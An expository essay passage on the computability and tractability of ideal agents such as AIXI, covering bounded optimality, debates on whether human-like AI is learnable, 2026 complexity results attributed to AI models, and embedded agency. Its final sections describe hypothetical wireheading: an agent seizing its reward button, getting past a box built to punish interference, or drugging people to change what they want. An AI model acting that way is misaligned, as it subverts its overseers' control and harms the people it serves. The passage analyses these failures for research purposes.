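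The sequences that require complex predictors are extremely slow to generate. Legg shows that one short program can learn every sequence whose nth digit, for all large enough n, takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute. This program is very slow, and a sequence designed to contradict it takes even longer to generate because doing so requires running the program first. These results therefore rule out a simple computable predictor for all computable sequences, but not one for all sequences that any computer could generate in practice.

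### Degrees of incomputability

Some uncomputable functions are harder to approximate than others. A function is limit computable if a program can keep revising its answer until it settles on the right one, even if nobody can tell when it has settled. One example is the halting function, which maps each program to "yes" if it eventually stops and "no" if it doesn't. The approximating program starts with the answer "no", runs the given program, and changes its answer to "yes" if the given program stops. No such method works for the harder question of whether a program stops on every possible input.

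Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent must at least be limit computable, because otherwise the theory could not guide practical research. Their results for agents with an endless, discounted future depend on what the agent knows and how exact it has to be:

| Agent | Within a chosen margin of the best | Exactly the best |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that knows its computable environment | computable | limit computable |
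| AIXI, revised definition | limit computable | not computable |
| AIXI, original definition | not limit computable for some reference machines | not limit computable for some reference machines |

Exact optimality is harder because of ties. In the lever example with four steps left, the two options are equally good, so AIXI may take either. But a program that only has improving estimates of their values may keep switching between them as first one estimate and then the other is slightly higher. If a small loss is acceptable, the program can be written to switch only when the other action's estimate is higher by more than a fixed margin, and it will eventually stop switching.

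Another difficulty with the original definition is that it ignores all rewards in futures that end. Some of AIXI's hypotheses are programs that stop producing observations, which one can interpret as the world ending. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another gives a reward of 0.01 and the world continues forever without further rewards. AIXI chooses the second action. To follow the original definition in general, an agent would have to determine which futures go on forever. Leike and Hutter's revised definition counts every reward the agent receives, so AIXI chooses the first action. With this definition, for every reference machine, a version of AIXI within any chosen margin of the best is limit computable.

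This version is limit computable but not computable. For one reference machine and a limited lifetime, Leike and Hutter construct a situation in which the agent can either accept a reward of 1/2 per step or bet that a particular program stops. The bet yields a reward of 1 per step if the program stops, and otherwise the world eventually ends. Anyone who could compute a policy whose expected return is always within 1/9 of the best possible could use it to solve the halting problem.

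Although AIXI cannot be computed, a lookup table can come as close as one likes to its score. For any fixed lifetime, a finite table contains AIXI's exact actions, so some program produces them. But no single program can return the right table for every lifetime. Computable policies almost as good as AIXI therefore exist, but no general procedure can both find them and recognise that it has found them.

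Genewein and colleagues write that AIXI can be "approximated from below" by increasingly powerful systems, while *On the Computability of AIXI* states in its abstract that finite computation can't approximate it. These statements can both be true, because the second is about the exact policy under the original definition. No agent can score higher than AIXI, so any approximation approaches its score from below, and computable agents can come arbitrarily close. For the revised version of AIXI, there is also a procedure that eventually gets within any chosen margin.

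Genewein and colleagues describe algorithms that are guaranteed to improve with more computation. Limit computability alone doesn't guarantee this, because a program's answers can get worse before they settle. They concede that, for the simplest such algorithms, the computation needed for steady gains in intelligence would grow very rapidly.

### Planning in a small, known world

Even an agent that knows exactly how its environment works can face questions that no algorithm can answer. Leike and Hutter cite a theorem by Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon about partially observable problems with no limit on the number of steps. It shows that no algorithm, given a complete description of such a problem, can always decide whether some policy achieves more than a given value.

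Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, constructs an undecidable problem with only seven states. The agent observes nothing, so a policy is just a list of actions, and each action moves the system between states with fixed, known probabilities. Only the probabilities of the starting states differ from case to case. No algorithm can correctly determine in every case whether some list of actions makes the probability of ending up in one particular state greater than 1/7.

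Rote's proof uses the Post correspondence problem, which resembles a game of dominoes. Each domino has one string of letters on top and another below, and the player may use each kind as often as they like. The player tries to lay dominoes in a row so that the top and bottom spell the same thing. For example, if one domino has "a" above "ab" and another has "bc" above "c", laying them in that order spells "abc" on both lines. No algorithm can decide for every set of dominoes whether a solution exists, even if each set has only five kinds.

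In Rote's construction, the starting probabilities encode the first domino and each action adds another. The final probability is greater than 1/7 exactly when the two lines match. Seven states are enough because a probability can have any number of decimal places, so the agent's belief state can store strings of any length.

With discounting, everything beyond some point adds less than the chosen margin, so a program only has to search all plans up to that point. A nearly optimal policy is therefore computable for an agent that knows its environment, although the program may never determine whether the exact value is above some threshold. Without discounting, as when the aim is to maximise the chance of ever reaching a goal, no algorithm can even approximate the best value in every case.

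Some cases are still solvable, as with the halting problem. For example, the tiger problem is partially observable and has no time limit, but its best policy is a simple counter.

### The choice of reference machine

Changing the reference machine can add a constant to Kolmogorov complexity, but this makes little difference to prediction in the long run. A predictor receives the next digit regardless of what it predicted, so bad starting weights cause only a limited number of extra mistakes.

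An agent, by contrast, sees only the results of the actions it takes. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a badly chosen machine can therefore mislead AIXI permanently. Suppose the machine gives about 99% of the weight to a hypothesis under which the world is normal as long as the agent sits still, but all rewards stop forever if it does anything else. The remaining 1% is divided among all computable environments in the usual way. If sitting still has an expected return of 0.02, AIXI sits still, because doing anything else has an expected return below 0.01. While it sits still, both parts of the mixture predict the same observations, so AIXI never gets evidence that the hypothesis is false.

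Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior, and they can construct one for any computable policy. For example, such a prior can make AIXI follow a policy that predicts only every third digit of a sequence correctly, so AIXI does worse than random guessing. The bias doesn't need a long program either, since with the numbers above, an ordinary program needs only seven extra bits to run on the biased machine.

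The intelligence score has the same weakness. For some reference machine, an agent that does nothing gets almost the highest possible score, and an AIXI built for one machine can get almost the lowest possible score on another. Hutter, who invented AIXI, and Leike conclude that it is a "relative theory", although they think it may still serve as a gold standard.

Bennett objects more generally to what he calls "computational dualism". He thinks theorists of AIXI treat software as separate from the hardware that interprets it, much as traditional dualists treat the mind as separate from the body. What a program does depends on its interpreter, so he argues that claims about the intelligence of software alone can't be objective.

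One reply is to use a natural machine. Legg and Hutter expect the constant to be small for any reasonable choice, and Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their counterexamples are unnatural. But nobody has a satisfactory definition of "natural". Markus Müller tried to find one by measuring how easily universal machines simulate each other, but the calculation has no stable result. One could instead require that programs translate easily to and from some trusted machine, but someone would still have to choose that machine.

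Another reply is to make the agent explore more than AIXI does. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts for a while as if it were true. Another exploring agent, BayesExp, achieves an average return that is close, in the long run, to the best still available to it, whatever the reference machine. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) each give a limit-computable agent based on BayesExp.

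This works well where mistakes are reversible. But BayesExp sometimes has to take actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous. It can also meet the standard by falling into a trap, because no better option is available once it is trapped. An agent may not survive testing every threat, but if it tests none, it may never learn which ones are real. Mathematics does not determine how cautious to be, so the agent needs some prior assumptions about its world.

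Genewein and colleagues suggest getting those assumptions from data by training a predictor on as much material from interesting sources as possible. This is a sensible way to build useful systems, but it makes the standard of intelligence depend on a particular world and on someone's choice of what is interesting.

### Computable approximations

One way to get a computable agent is to replace the parts of AIXI that no program can calculate. MC-AIXI, which Joel Veness and colleagues published in 2011, uses a much smaller set of hypotheses that predict what comes next from recent events, and it samples possible futures at random instead of considering all of them. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior makes the agent computable by giving less weight to hypotheses that take a long time to run. Genewein and colleagues say such versions remain impractical.

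A neural network trained to predict many different environments could also approximate AIXI's mixture. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) examines agents that plan with such a network. The network can be accurate on average and still make large errors in rare environments or after actions that were rare in training. Planning makes this worse because the agent looks for actions with high predicted returns, including some whose predicted returns are high only because the network is wrong.

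Suwandi proves that the extra prediction error in an environment μ can be as large as roughly κ · η · 2^K(μ). Here η is the network's average extra error in training, measured in bits, and κ is the largest factor by which the agent reaches any situation more often than the training policy did. If η is 0.001 and κ is 1, the product is about 1 for an environment with 10 bits of complexity and about 1,000 for one with 20 bits. The error can't exceed 2 per step, so the guarantee soon becomes useless as complexity grows. Infinitely many computable environments reach this order of error, even when the predictor is computable.

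These are worst cases. For bounded returns, Suwandi shows that the agent's estimate of a policy's value is nearly right if the network is accurate in training and the policy is unlikely to reach situations that training rarely covered. But he notes that existing arguments for language models approximating Solomonoff's method don't show that any deployed model is accurate enough. That leaves a gap in Genewein and colleagues' suggestion that current techniques, with planning added, could approach AIXI.

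### Three meanings of "intelligence is computable"

If "intelligence" means the behaviour of the ideal agent, it is not computable. Leike and Hutter's proof holds for every reference machine, and faster computers would not change this.

If "intelligence" means the behaviour of a program running on a digital computer, the claim that intelligence is computable is true by definition. It is equally true of a chess program and a program that prints the same letter forever, so we can't infer from it how intelligent a machine could become.

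The claim is substantive if it means that computable agents can come close to the ideal. In one sense they can, because a large enough lookup table does, but how close an agent comes to AIXI's score depends on the choice of reference machine. A useful version of the claim would have to specify which environments matter, how close to the best return an agent can get in them, and how much computation it needs.

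## What can be computed in the time available

A function can be computable and still be useless to an agent, because the answer comes too late. Chess is finite, so a program can find the best move in any position by searching every continuation. Russell and Subramanian point out that such a program may take 10^50 times too long. In a tournament, it would run out of time and lose.

They therefore distinguish computable agent functions from feasible ones. An agent function is feasible on a given machine if some program running on that machine produces each action on time. If the program is still computing when an action is due, the agent does nothing, and that counts as its action. A program that is too slow therefore has a different agent function from the one its designer wanted. Feasibility, unlike computability, depends on the machine's speed, and far fewer functions are feasible than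 computable.

### How running time grows

Complexity theory studies how much time and memory a computation needs as its input gets longer. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. In exponential time, the number of steps grows like 2^n. At a billion steps per second, the difference looks like this:

| Input length n | n³ steps | 2^n steps |
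|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 microseconds | 1 millisecond |
| 50 | 0.1 milliseconds | 13 days |
| 100 | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |

A computer a thousand times faster could run the n³ algorithm on inputs ten times as long in the same time, but it could run the 2^n algorithm only on inputs about ten units longer.

Theorists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time. This is a rule of thumb, since n^100 steps would be hopeless in practice. They sort yes-or-no problems into classes, three of which matter here:

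- **P** contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time.
- **NP** contains the problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time.
- **PSPACE** contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

3-SAT is a standard example of a problem in NP. Its input is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, such as "x is true, or y is true, or z is false". Each condition offers at most three alternatives, and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of values satisfies all the conditions. Checking one assignment is quick, but n variables have 2^n assignments.

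A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. 3-SAT is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for thousands of problems in scheduling, routing and design. PSPACE contains all of NP, because a program can try every possible proof in turn and reuse the same memory. Most theorists believe that P, NP and PSPACE all differ, but nobody has proved even that P differs from PSPACE. Showing that a problem is hard for NP or PSPACE therefore shows that it is intractable only if that class differs from P.

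### Planning with a deadline

Without a limit on the number of steps, some planning problems are undecidable even in a small, known world. A limit makes planning computable, because a program can compare all possible plans. In 1987, Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis worked out how hard planning is when the number of steps is at most the number of states.

If the agent always sees the state, an algorithm can find the best actions in polynomial time. It starts with the last step, finds the best action in each state, and works backwards. If the agent sees nothing, a plan is a list of actions, and deciding whether any list reaches a given expected return is NP-hard. If the agent sees part of the state, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is one of the hardest problems in PSPACE.

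Partial observations make planning harder because the agent needs an instruction for every sequence of observations it might receive. With two possible observations per step, there are about 10^15 sequences after 50 steps. A program can examine them one branch at a time with little memory, but every known method has to examine an enormous number of branches in some cases. Some problems have shortcuts. For example, the best policy for the tiger problem needs only a five-setting counter.

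The favorable result for agents that see the state is also limited, because the computation time is polynomial in the number of states. A world described by 50 yes-or-no facts has 2^50 states.

### Choosing the best program

Russell and Subramanian's answer is to look for the best program instead of the best action. A program l is bounded-optimal for a machine M and a set of environments E if

l = arg max V(l′, M, E), over all programs l′ that M can run

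V is the agent's expected performance when M runs the program in those environments, including the effects of any delay. Perfect rationality maximises the same quantity over all agent functions, including those that no program can produce in time.

One of their examples is a machine that reads the address on each letter and has to send the letter to the right bin before the next one arrives. To show how a deadline affects the choice of program, they describe three decision rules that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers with expected rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. Suppose an exact calculation takes 12 seconds and earns 1. An answer that misses the deadline earns nothing.

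| Deadline | 2-second rule | 5-second rule | 7-second rule | Exact calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 seconds | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 seconds | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Random, between 0 and 10 seconds | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0 |

The exact calculation is the worst choice in every row. If the deadline is known, the best program runs the single best rule that finishes in time. If the deadline is random, the machine can run several rules in sequence and use the best answer it has when time runs out. Here, running the 2-second rule before the 5-second rule gives 0.25, the same as running the 5-second rule alone, because the benefit of an early answer exactly cancels the loss from delaying the 5-second rule.

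An agent could instead try to work out the best way to think before each decision, but that calculation also takes time and is often harder than the original problem. Under bounded optimality, the designer can do this work in advance, once for all the decisions the agent will face.

This standard can always be met, unlike perfect rationality. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^67,108,864 different programs, and at least one of them must have the highest expected score in tournament chess, though nobody knows which. Russell and Subramanian found provably best programs only for much simpler machines, which run fixed sequences of rules like those above. They also defined a looser standard, under which a program need only match the best one when run on a machine that is faster by some constant factor.

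Bounded optimality still uses expected return, but defines success relative to the machine the agent runs on. A faster processor can change which policy an agent should follow, even in the same environment. This doesn't happen with Legg and Hutter's score, because their environments do not advance until the agent acts.

Limits on computation can change how agents should treat each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other. Two players with unlimited reasoning who know how many rounds they will play betray each other in every round. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman that players with limited memory can reach almost complete cooperation.

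### Whether learning a human-like policy is intractable

Designers now get most of their programs by training them on data, so it matters how hard it is to find a program this way. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) accepts that human thought is a kind of computation, but argues that learning a program that behaves like a human is intractable.

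They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect error-free examples of situations and what people do in them. She may use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program A, no longer than K bits, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation drawn at random, n is the length of its description in bits, B is the set of possible behaviours and B_s is the set of behaviours a person might show in that situation. If people might do any of 10 things out of 1,000, random guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and Ingenia's program only has to do slightly better. The margin ε(n) may shrink as descriptions get longer, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. Her method may fail most of the time, as long as its chance of success also shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

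The proof is a reduction, which means that it turns a solution to this problem into a solution to another that is already known to be hard:

1. The other problem is called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies random examples, each pairing a string of n bits with a single bit, and promises that one of two things is true. Either an efficient program of at most k bits predicts the single bit perfectly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to determine which.
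2. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard.
3. Suppose Ingenia had a polynomial-time method that worked for every source of examples. One could give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with K equal to k, and test the resulting program on new examples.
4. If a perfect program exists, repeating this enough times will almost certainly produce a program that beats guessing. If no program of that size beats guessing, the method can't produce one. The tests therefore reveal which half of the promise is true.
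5. Ingenia's method would then provide a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP. If no such algorithm exists, her method can't exist either.

The last step assumes that NP is not contained in BPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. This assumption is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this theorem that AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys" that behave unlike humans in exponentially many situations, however impressive they look in casual tests. They also reject claims that human-level AI is inevitable, arguing that no tractable procedure can be guaranteed to find it.

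### The objection about the data

The proof requires a method that works for every source of examples that a program can efficiently generate. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) objects that human behaviour is just one source, with a lot of structure. Chess players' moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. A method could learn from human behaviour and still fail on the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance.

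The proof does not depend on the examples coming from people. Guerzhoy points out that one could replace human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and "prove" that learning to classify them is intractable. Neural networks learned to classify them in 2012. The same reasoning would apply even to the trivial task of learning whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale.

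This objection succeeds against the claim about human-like AI. The theorem shows that no fast method learns from every source, but applying it to people requires showing that human behaviour is one of the hard sources. One could try to repair the argument by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including some whose results are impossible to predict from examples. Guerzhoy replies that people do long calculations on paper, and that the task may become much easier if the training data include the intermediate steps. If someone deliberately left out crucial information, such as the key to an encrypted message, failure to predict the message would tell us little about AI.

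The theorem also depends on the memory limit. If Ingenia's method could return a program longer than k bits, that program might beat guessing even when no program within that limit does, and the test would give the wrong answer. The proof therefore doesn't show that learning is still hard for an engineer with much more memory than the best program needs.

A language model chooses the next piece of text from about 100,000 possibilities, and it matches what people write far more often than random guessing would. Van Rooij and colleagues, however, claim that real AI systems fail even the low standard in their theorem. They allow for success in trivially simple situations and predict failure as situations get more complex, but the theorem doesn't specify how complex a situation has to be before systems fail.

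*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) repeats the objection and adds an argument from evolution. If no tractable physical process can produce beings with human-level language, their appearance on Earth was almost impossibly lucky. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt P ≠ NP than to believe in such luck, but does not claim to have proved that human-like behaviour is learnable. This is a weaker reply. Evolution did not learn from examples of human behaviour, and it succeeded once, over billions of years, whereas intractability concerns how the computation required grows as problems get larger.

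### Worst cases and typical cases

An NP-hardness result concerns the hardest inputs of each length. It doesn't show that a particular input is hard, or that most are. If every condition in a 3-SAT problem has only two alternatives, a polynomial-time algorithm can solve it. Engineers regularly use general-purpose programs to solve satisfiability problems with many thousands of variables. This works because problems in chip design and software checking have structure that the programs can exploit.

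This gap matters especially for learning. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) explains that learning problems are average-case problems because their examples are drawn at random from a distribution. It is therefore difficult to prove them hard from worst-case assumptions such as P ≠ NP.

Cryptography provides better evidence that some things are hard to learn. A pseudorandom function is quick to compute for anyone who has a secret key, but no efficient observer without the key can distinguish its outputs from random ones, so nobody without the key can learn the function from examples in polynomial time. Suppose an environment shows the agent a number at each step and rewards it for predicting the function's output for that number. The best policy is a short, fast program, but no fast learner can find it. So if secure cryptography exists, some agent functions are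 feasible to compute but not to learn. Whether anything like this occurs in ordinary human behaviour is an empirical question.

### The assumptions refuted in 2026

Conditional results are only as secure as their assumptions, and several well-known assumptions failed in October 2026. In the table, ε is any fixed positive number.

| Assumption | What it claims | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
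| P ≠ PSPACE | Not every PSPACE problem has a polynomial-time algorithm | unproved, widely believed |
| NP not contained in BPP | Not every NP problem has a fast randomised algorithm | unproved, widely believed |
| 3SUM hypothesis | Finding three numbers out of n that add up to zero takes more than n^(2−ε) steps | false |
| All-pairs shortest paths hypothesis | Finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n places takes more than n^(3−ε) steps | false |
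| Exponential Time Hypothesis | 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero | false |
| Satisfiability Hypothesis | Problems like 3-SAT, with conditions of any length, take more than 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps for inputs of length L | unproved, still plausible |

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) hypotheses with a proof that originally came from an internal Anthropic model. Its algorithms bring the running-time exponent below 2 for 3SUM and below 3 for APSP.

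The evidence for these hypotheses had been thin. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch published a note he had written two years earlier. He believed both hypotheses at the time, but observed that the main evidence was that many people had failed to find faster algorithms. Only about 15 to 20 problems were known to be equivalent to each. P ≠ NP has stronger support, because a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

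Later the same month, OpenAI and Anthropic each disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis by finding an algorithm that counts the solutions of a 3-SAT problem in time 2^o(n), where the exponent grows more slowly than n. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that a Claude model discovered Anthropic's algorithm, which has a computer-checked proof. A stronger form of the hypothesis is also false, because it implies the original.

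The result has no practical effect. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type gain nothing on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2^6000 variables, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Lance Fortnow adds in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the method gives nothing new for problems such as finding the shortest tour of n cities, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

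*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. The paper proves that many earlier lower bounds on running time still hold under this hypothesis, with slightly smaller exponents.

The results on planning and on learning from arbitrary examples don't depend on the refuted hypotheses, so they still hold. But they rule out only polynomial-time algorithms, which is not enough to support van Rooij and colleagues' prediction of "astronomical" resource demands. An algorithm that takes n^(log₂ n) steps does not run in polynomial time, yet at a billion steps per second it would handle an input of length 100 in about five and a half hours.

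The Satisfiability Hypothesis would rule out an algorithm like that for any NP-hard problem, but the reduction determines how fast the running time must grow. If a reduction turns a 3-SAT problem of size s into a learning problem of size s^10, Brunner and colleagues' method gives a lower bound of roughly 2^(L^0.1) steps for a learning problem of size L. For an input of ten billion symbols, that is about a thousand steps, fewer than it takes to read the input.

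## An agent that is part of the environment it acts on

AIXI, the universal intelligence score and bounded optimality all separate an agent from its environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this separation with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees only the screen and acts only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his mind, and nothing in the game can change him. The paper's other character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to influence. She is smaller than that world and made of the same materials, so it can alter or destroy her.

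They call agents like Alexei "dualistic" and agents like Emmy "embedded". AIXI is dualistic because it assumes that nothing in its environment can overwrite its policy (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025, *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*). Every real machine is embedded. For example, someone can unplug a robot's processor, and a fault can flip the physical switches that make up its memory.

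### The anvil

In a common thought experiment, an anvil hangs above the agent's own computer. Suppose the computer sits on a workbench and controls a robot, which has ten steps left and earns 1 point for each step it spends wiping the bench. The robot could instead pull a rope, which earns 5 points at once but drops the anvil on the computer.

| Plan | Return a dualistic agent calculates | Actual return |
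|---|---|---|
| Wipe for ten steps | 10 | 10 |
| Pull the rope, then wipe for nine steps | 14 | 5 |

The error comes from assuming that the agent will always exist to choose its next action. A dualistic agent can learn that an anvil would smash the robot's arm, because the arm is part of the environment. It can also learn from watching other computers that they stop working when an anvil crushes them. But in its simplest models, its own commands come from outside the world and reach the arm no matter what happens to the computer on the bench.

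AIXI can partly account for the danger, because under some of its hypotheses all rewards stop when the anvil falls. If these hypotheses had more than four-ninths of the total weight, AIXI would leave the rope alone. It still could not represent the reason, which is that its own calculation would end. Its observations so far may fit both kinds of hypothesis equally well, and it can't learn from its mistake afterwards. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, warn that an agent may take great risks if it does not recognise that something could alter its computer or memory.

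### Tampering with rewards and programs

The reward signal also passes through the physical world. Demski and Garrabrant imagine programmers who press a button whenever AIXI does something they like. AIXI would get more reward by seizing the button than by pleasing the programmers, a problem called wireheading. Hiding the button in a box that punishes interference doesn't remove the motive, because a capable enough agent still gains by getting past the box's defenses.

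Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that the agent should instead evaluate its plans with the utility function it has now. Suppose this function counts clean rooms. One plan is to clean eight rooms and receive eight presses of the button, and another is to seize the button and press it a thousand times. An agent that predicts its future reward prefers the second plan, while Dewey's agent values it at zero.

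Someone still has to specify the utility function. If it refers to what people want, the agent could raise its score by changing what they want. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a drug that makes people care only about taking more of it. Wireheading shows that an agent can gain by corrupting a number it receives from the world. It is not an argument against expected return in general, because both kinds of agent maximise an expected number.

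An agent that can rewrite its own program also has to trust its future self without predicting every choice that self will make. Demski and Garrabrant write that, in formal logic, an agent that trusts its future self because it trusts its own reasoning becomes inconsistent. They add that an agent that trusts its future self without any reason may put off a task forever, because it can always do it later. The known solutions cover only limited cases, such as agents that aim for a good-enough result.

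### An agent that can predict itself

Choosing the best action requires comparing what would happen under each alternative. This is harder for an agent that can work out which action it will take. If it is certain that it will take a $10 note, the probability of any outcome given that it takes a $5 note is 0/0, which is undefined.

Demski and Garrabrant show that an agent that relies on logic can do even worse. Their agent knows its own program and may take either $5 or $10. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 would leave it with more money than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0".

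1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent eventually finds it and takes the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true. The second half is true as well, because logicians count an "if" statement as true when its condition is false, and the agent doesn't take the $10.
3. So if P has a proof, P is true, and this fact is itself provable.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, says that whenever one can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", one can also prove P.
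5. P therefore has a proof, and an agent that searches for long enough takes the $5.

One remedy is to make the agent occasionally act at random, so that it can't be sure what it will do and it gathers experience of every action. But the agent can learn the wrong lesson, because an action taken at random can have different consequences from the same action taken as a policy. A security guard who steals once in a random lapse might escape punishment, but nobody would hire a guard who steals as a matter of policy. Demski and Garrabrant argue that nobody has a general account of what "the best action" means for an agent that reasons about itself as part of the world, though they don't expect real machines to take the smaller note.

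Other parts of the world may be able to predict the agent too. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who has read a deterministic program can beat it in every round, but a program that chooses at random still wins a third of the time. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) similarly reports that embedded agents whose choices nobody can predict can earn more than deterministic ones.

### Why two ideal agents cannot model each other

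An embedded agent can't store a complete model of its world, because such a model would have to include the agent itself in full detail. A short program can still describe a very large world, so the agent might know the exact laws of physics but be unable to work out their consequences. Ordinary probability theory can't represent this kind of ignorance, because it requires anyone who is certain of some axioms to be certain of every theorem that follows from them.

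AIXI has unlimited computation, but it considers only computable hypotheses and is itself incomputable, so none of its hypotheses can contain it. This causes a practical problem when two AIXIs interact. A Bayesian agent's predictions are guaranteed to converge to the truth if its prior gives the true environment positive weight, a condition called a "grain of truth". Each AIXI's true environment contains the other AIXI, so neither meets the condition.

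*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains why adding the missing agent to the list of hypotheses leads to a regress. When the second agent adds the first agent's policy to its list, its own best policy may change. The first agent then has to add this new policy, which may change its own best policy, and so on. The agents need a list that already includes the best policies of agents who use that same list. Computable agents face a similar problem, because if each tries to predict the other by running the other's program, neither finishes.

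AIXI's predictions can still be useful when none of its hypotheses is true. A Bayesian predictor that gives a hypothesis an initial weight of 1/32 can do worse than that hypothesis by at most 5 bits in total, however long it runs. AIXI therefore predicts almost as well as any computable predictor, even in a world that isn't computable. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that the existing proofs that AIXI acts well assume that one of its hypotheses is true. Without that assumption, its beliefs might swing between hypotheses forever.

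### Reflective oracles

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way to avoid the regress, using reflective oracles. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. An oracle for the halting problem can determine whether any ordinary program stops, but not whether programs that use the oracle stop. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that use that same oracle. Each question is whether the probability that a given program outputs 1 is greater than some number q.

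A reflective oracle can avoid contradiction by answering some questions at random. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 after a "yes" and 1 after a "no". If the oracle always answers "yes", the program never outputs 1, and if it always answers "no", the program always outputs 1, so both answers are wrong. But the oracle may answer at random when the probability equals the threshold in the question, which here is 1/2. If it says "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, and there is no contradiction.

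Random play solves rock-paper-scissors in the same way. If both players choose each move a third of the time, each can predict the other's probabilities correctly and neither gains by changing strategy. With a reflective oracle, a version of AIXI can include other agents of its own kind among its hypotheses.

A reflective oracle is uncomputable, but a program can approximate one kind in the limit. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider reflective AIXI an "excellent" and perhaps underappreciated approach. They add that reflective AIXI still has unlimited computation, so it's not clear how it would treat opportunities to improve its own program. The agents also have to share an oracle, which means much of what makes their predictions agree is set up before they meet.

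### Predicting one's own actions

A more direct fix is to have the agent predict its own actions along with its observations. Wyeth and Hutter examine such an agent, joint AIXI, in a world where it chooses 0 or 1 and always receives that number as its reward. They show that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes permanently confident that the next reward will match its action.

This failure is weaker than it first appears, because no program can produce the sequences in question and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose them. Wyeth and Hutter also show that after a standard adjustment to make the probabilities add up to 1, the agent learns to predict any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions it takes. They leave open whether this extends to environments that involve chance.

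*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines this idea with a new kind of oracle. Its agents consider whole universes, each generating both the agent's actions and its observations. The oracle answers questions about the agent's own predictions, such as whether the probability that the next bit is 1 exceeds 0.7. The paper proves that a consistent oracle of this kind exists, and that the resulting list of universes includes every computable universe as well as universes containing these agents.

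Predicting oneself can change which action looks best. Suppose two copies of an agent play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both betray; a lone betrayer gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that believes the other will make the same choice with probability p expects 3p from cooperating and 5 − 4p from betraying, so it cooperates if p is above 5/7. A universe with two copies of one program has a shorter description than a universe with two unrelated programs, so the weights tend to favour such similarities.

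Many decision theorists reject this reasoning because the agent's choice does not cause its twin's choice, and betrayal gives the agent a better outcome whatever the twin does. But the paper argues that an embedded agent's choice is an event in the universe, so ignoring what it reveals about similar agents makes predictions worse. The mathematics shows which choice follows from each rule, but not which rule is rational.

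The anvil example shows the difference between two versions of these agents. One plans all its future actions, replacing the actions it predicts with the best ones available, so it can still calculate a return of 14 for pulling the rope. The other plans only its next action and predicts the rest from its model of itself. If it has learned that crushed computers stop working, and that this applies to its own, it correctly values pulling the rope at 5.

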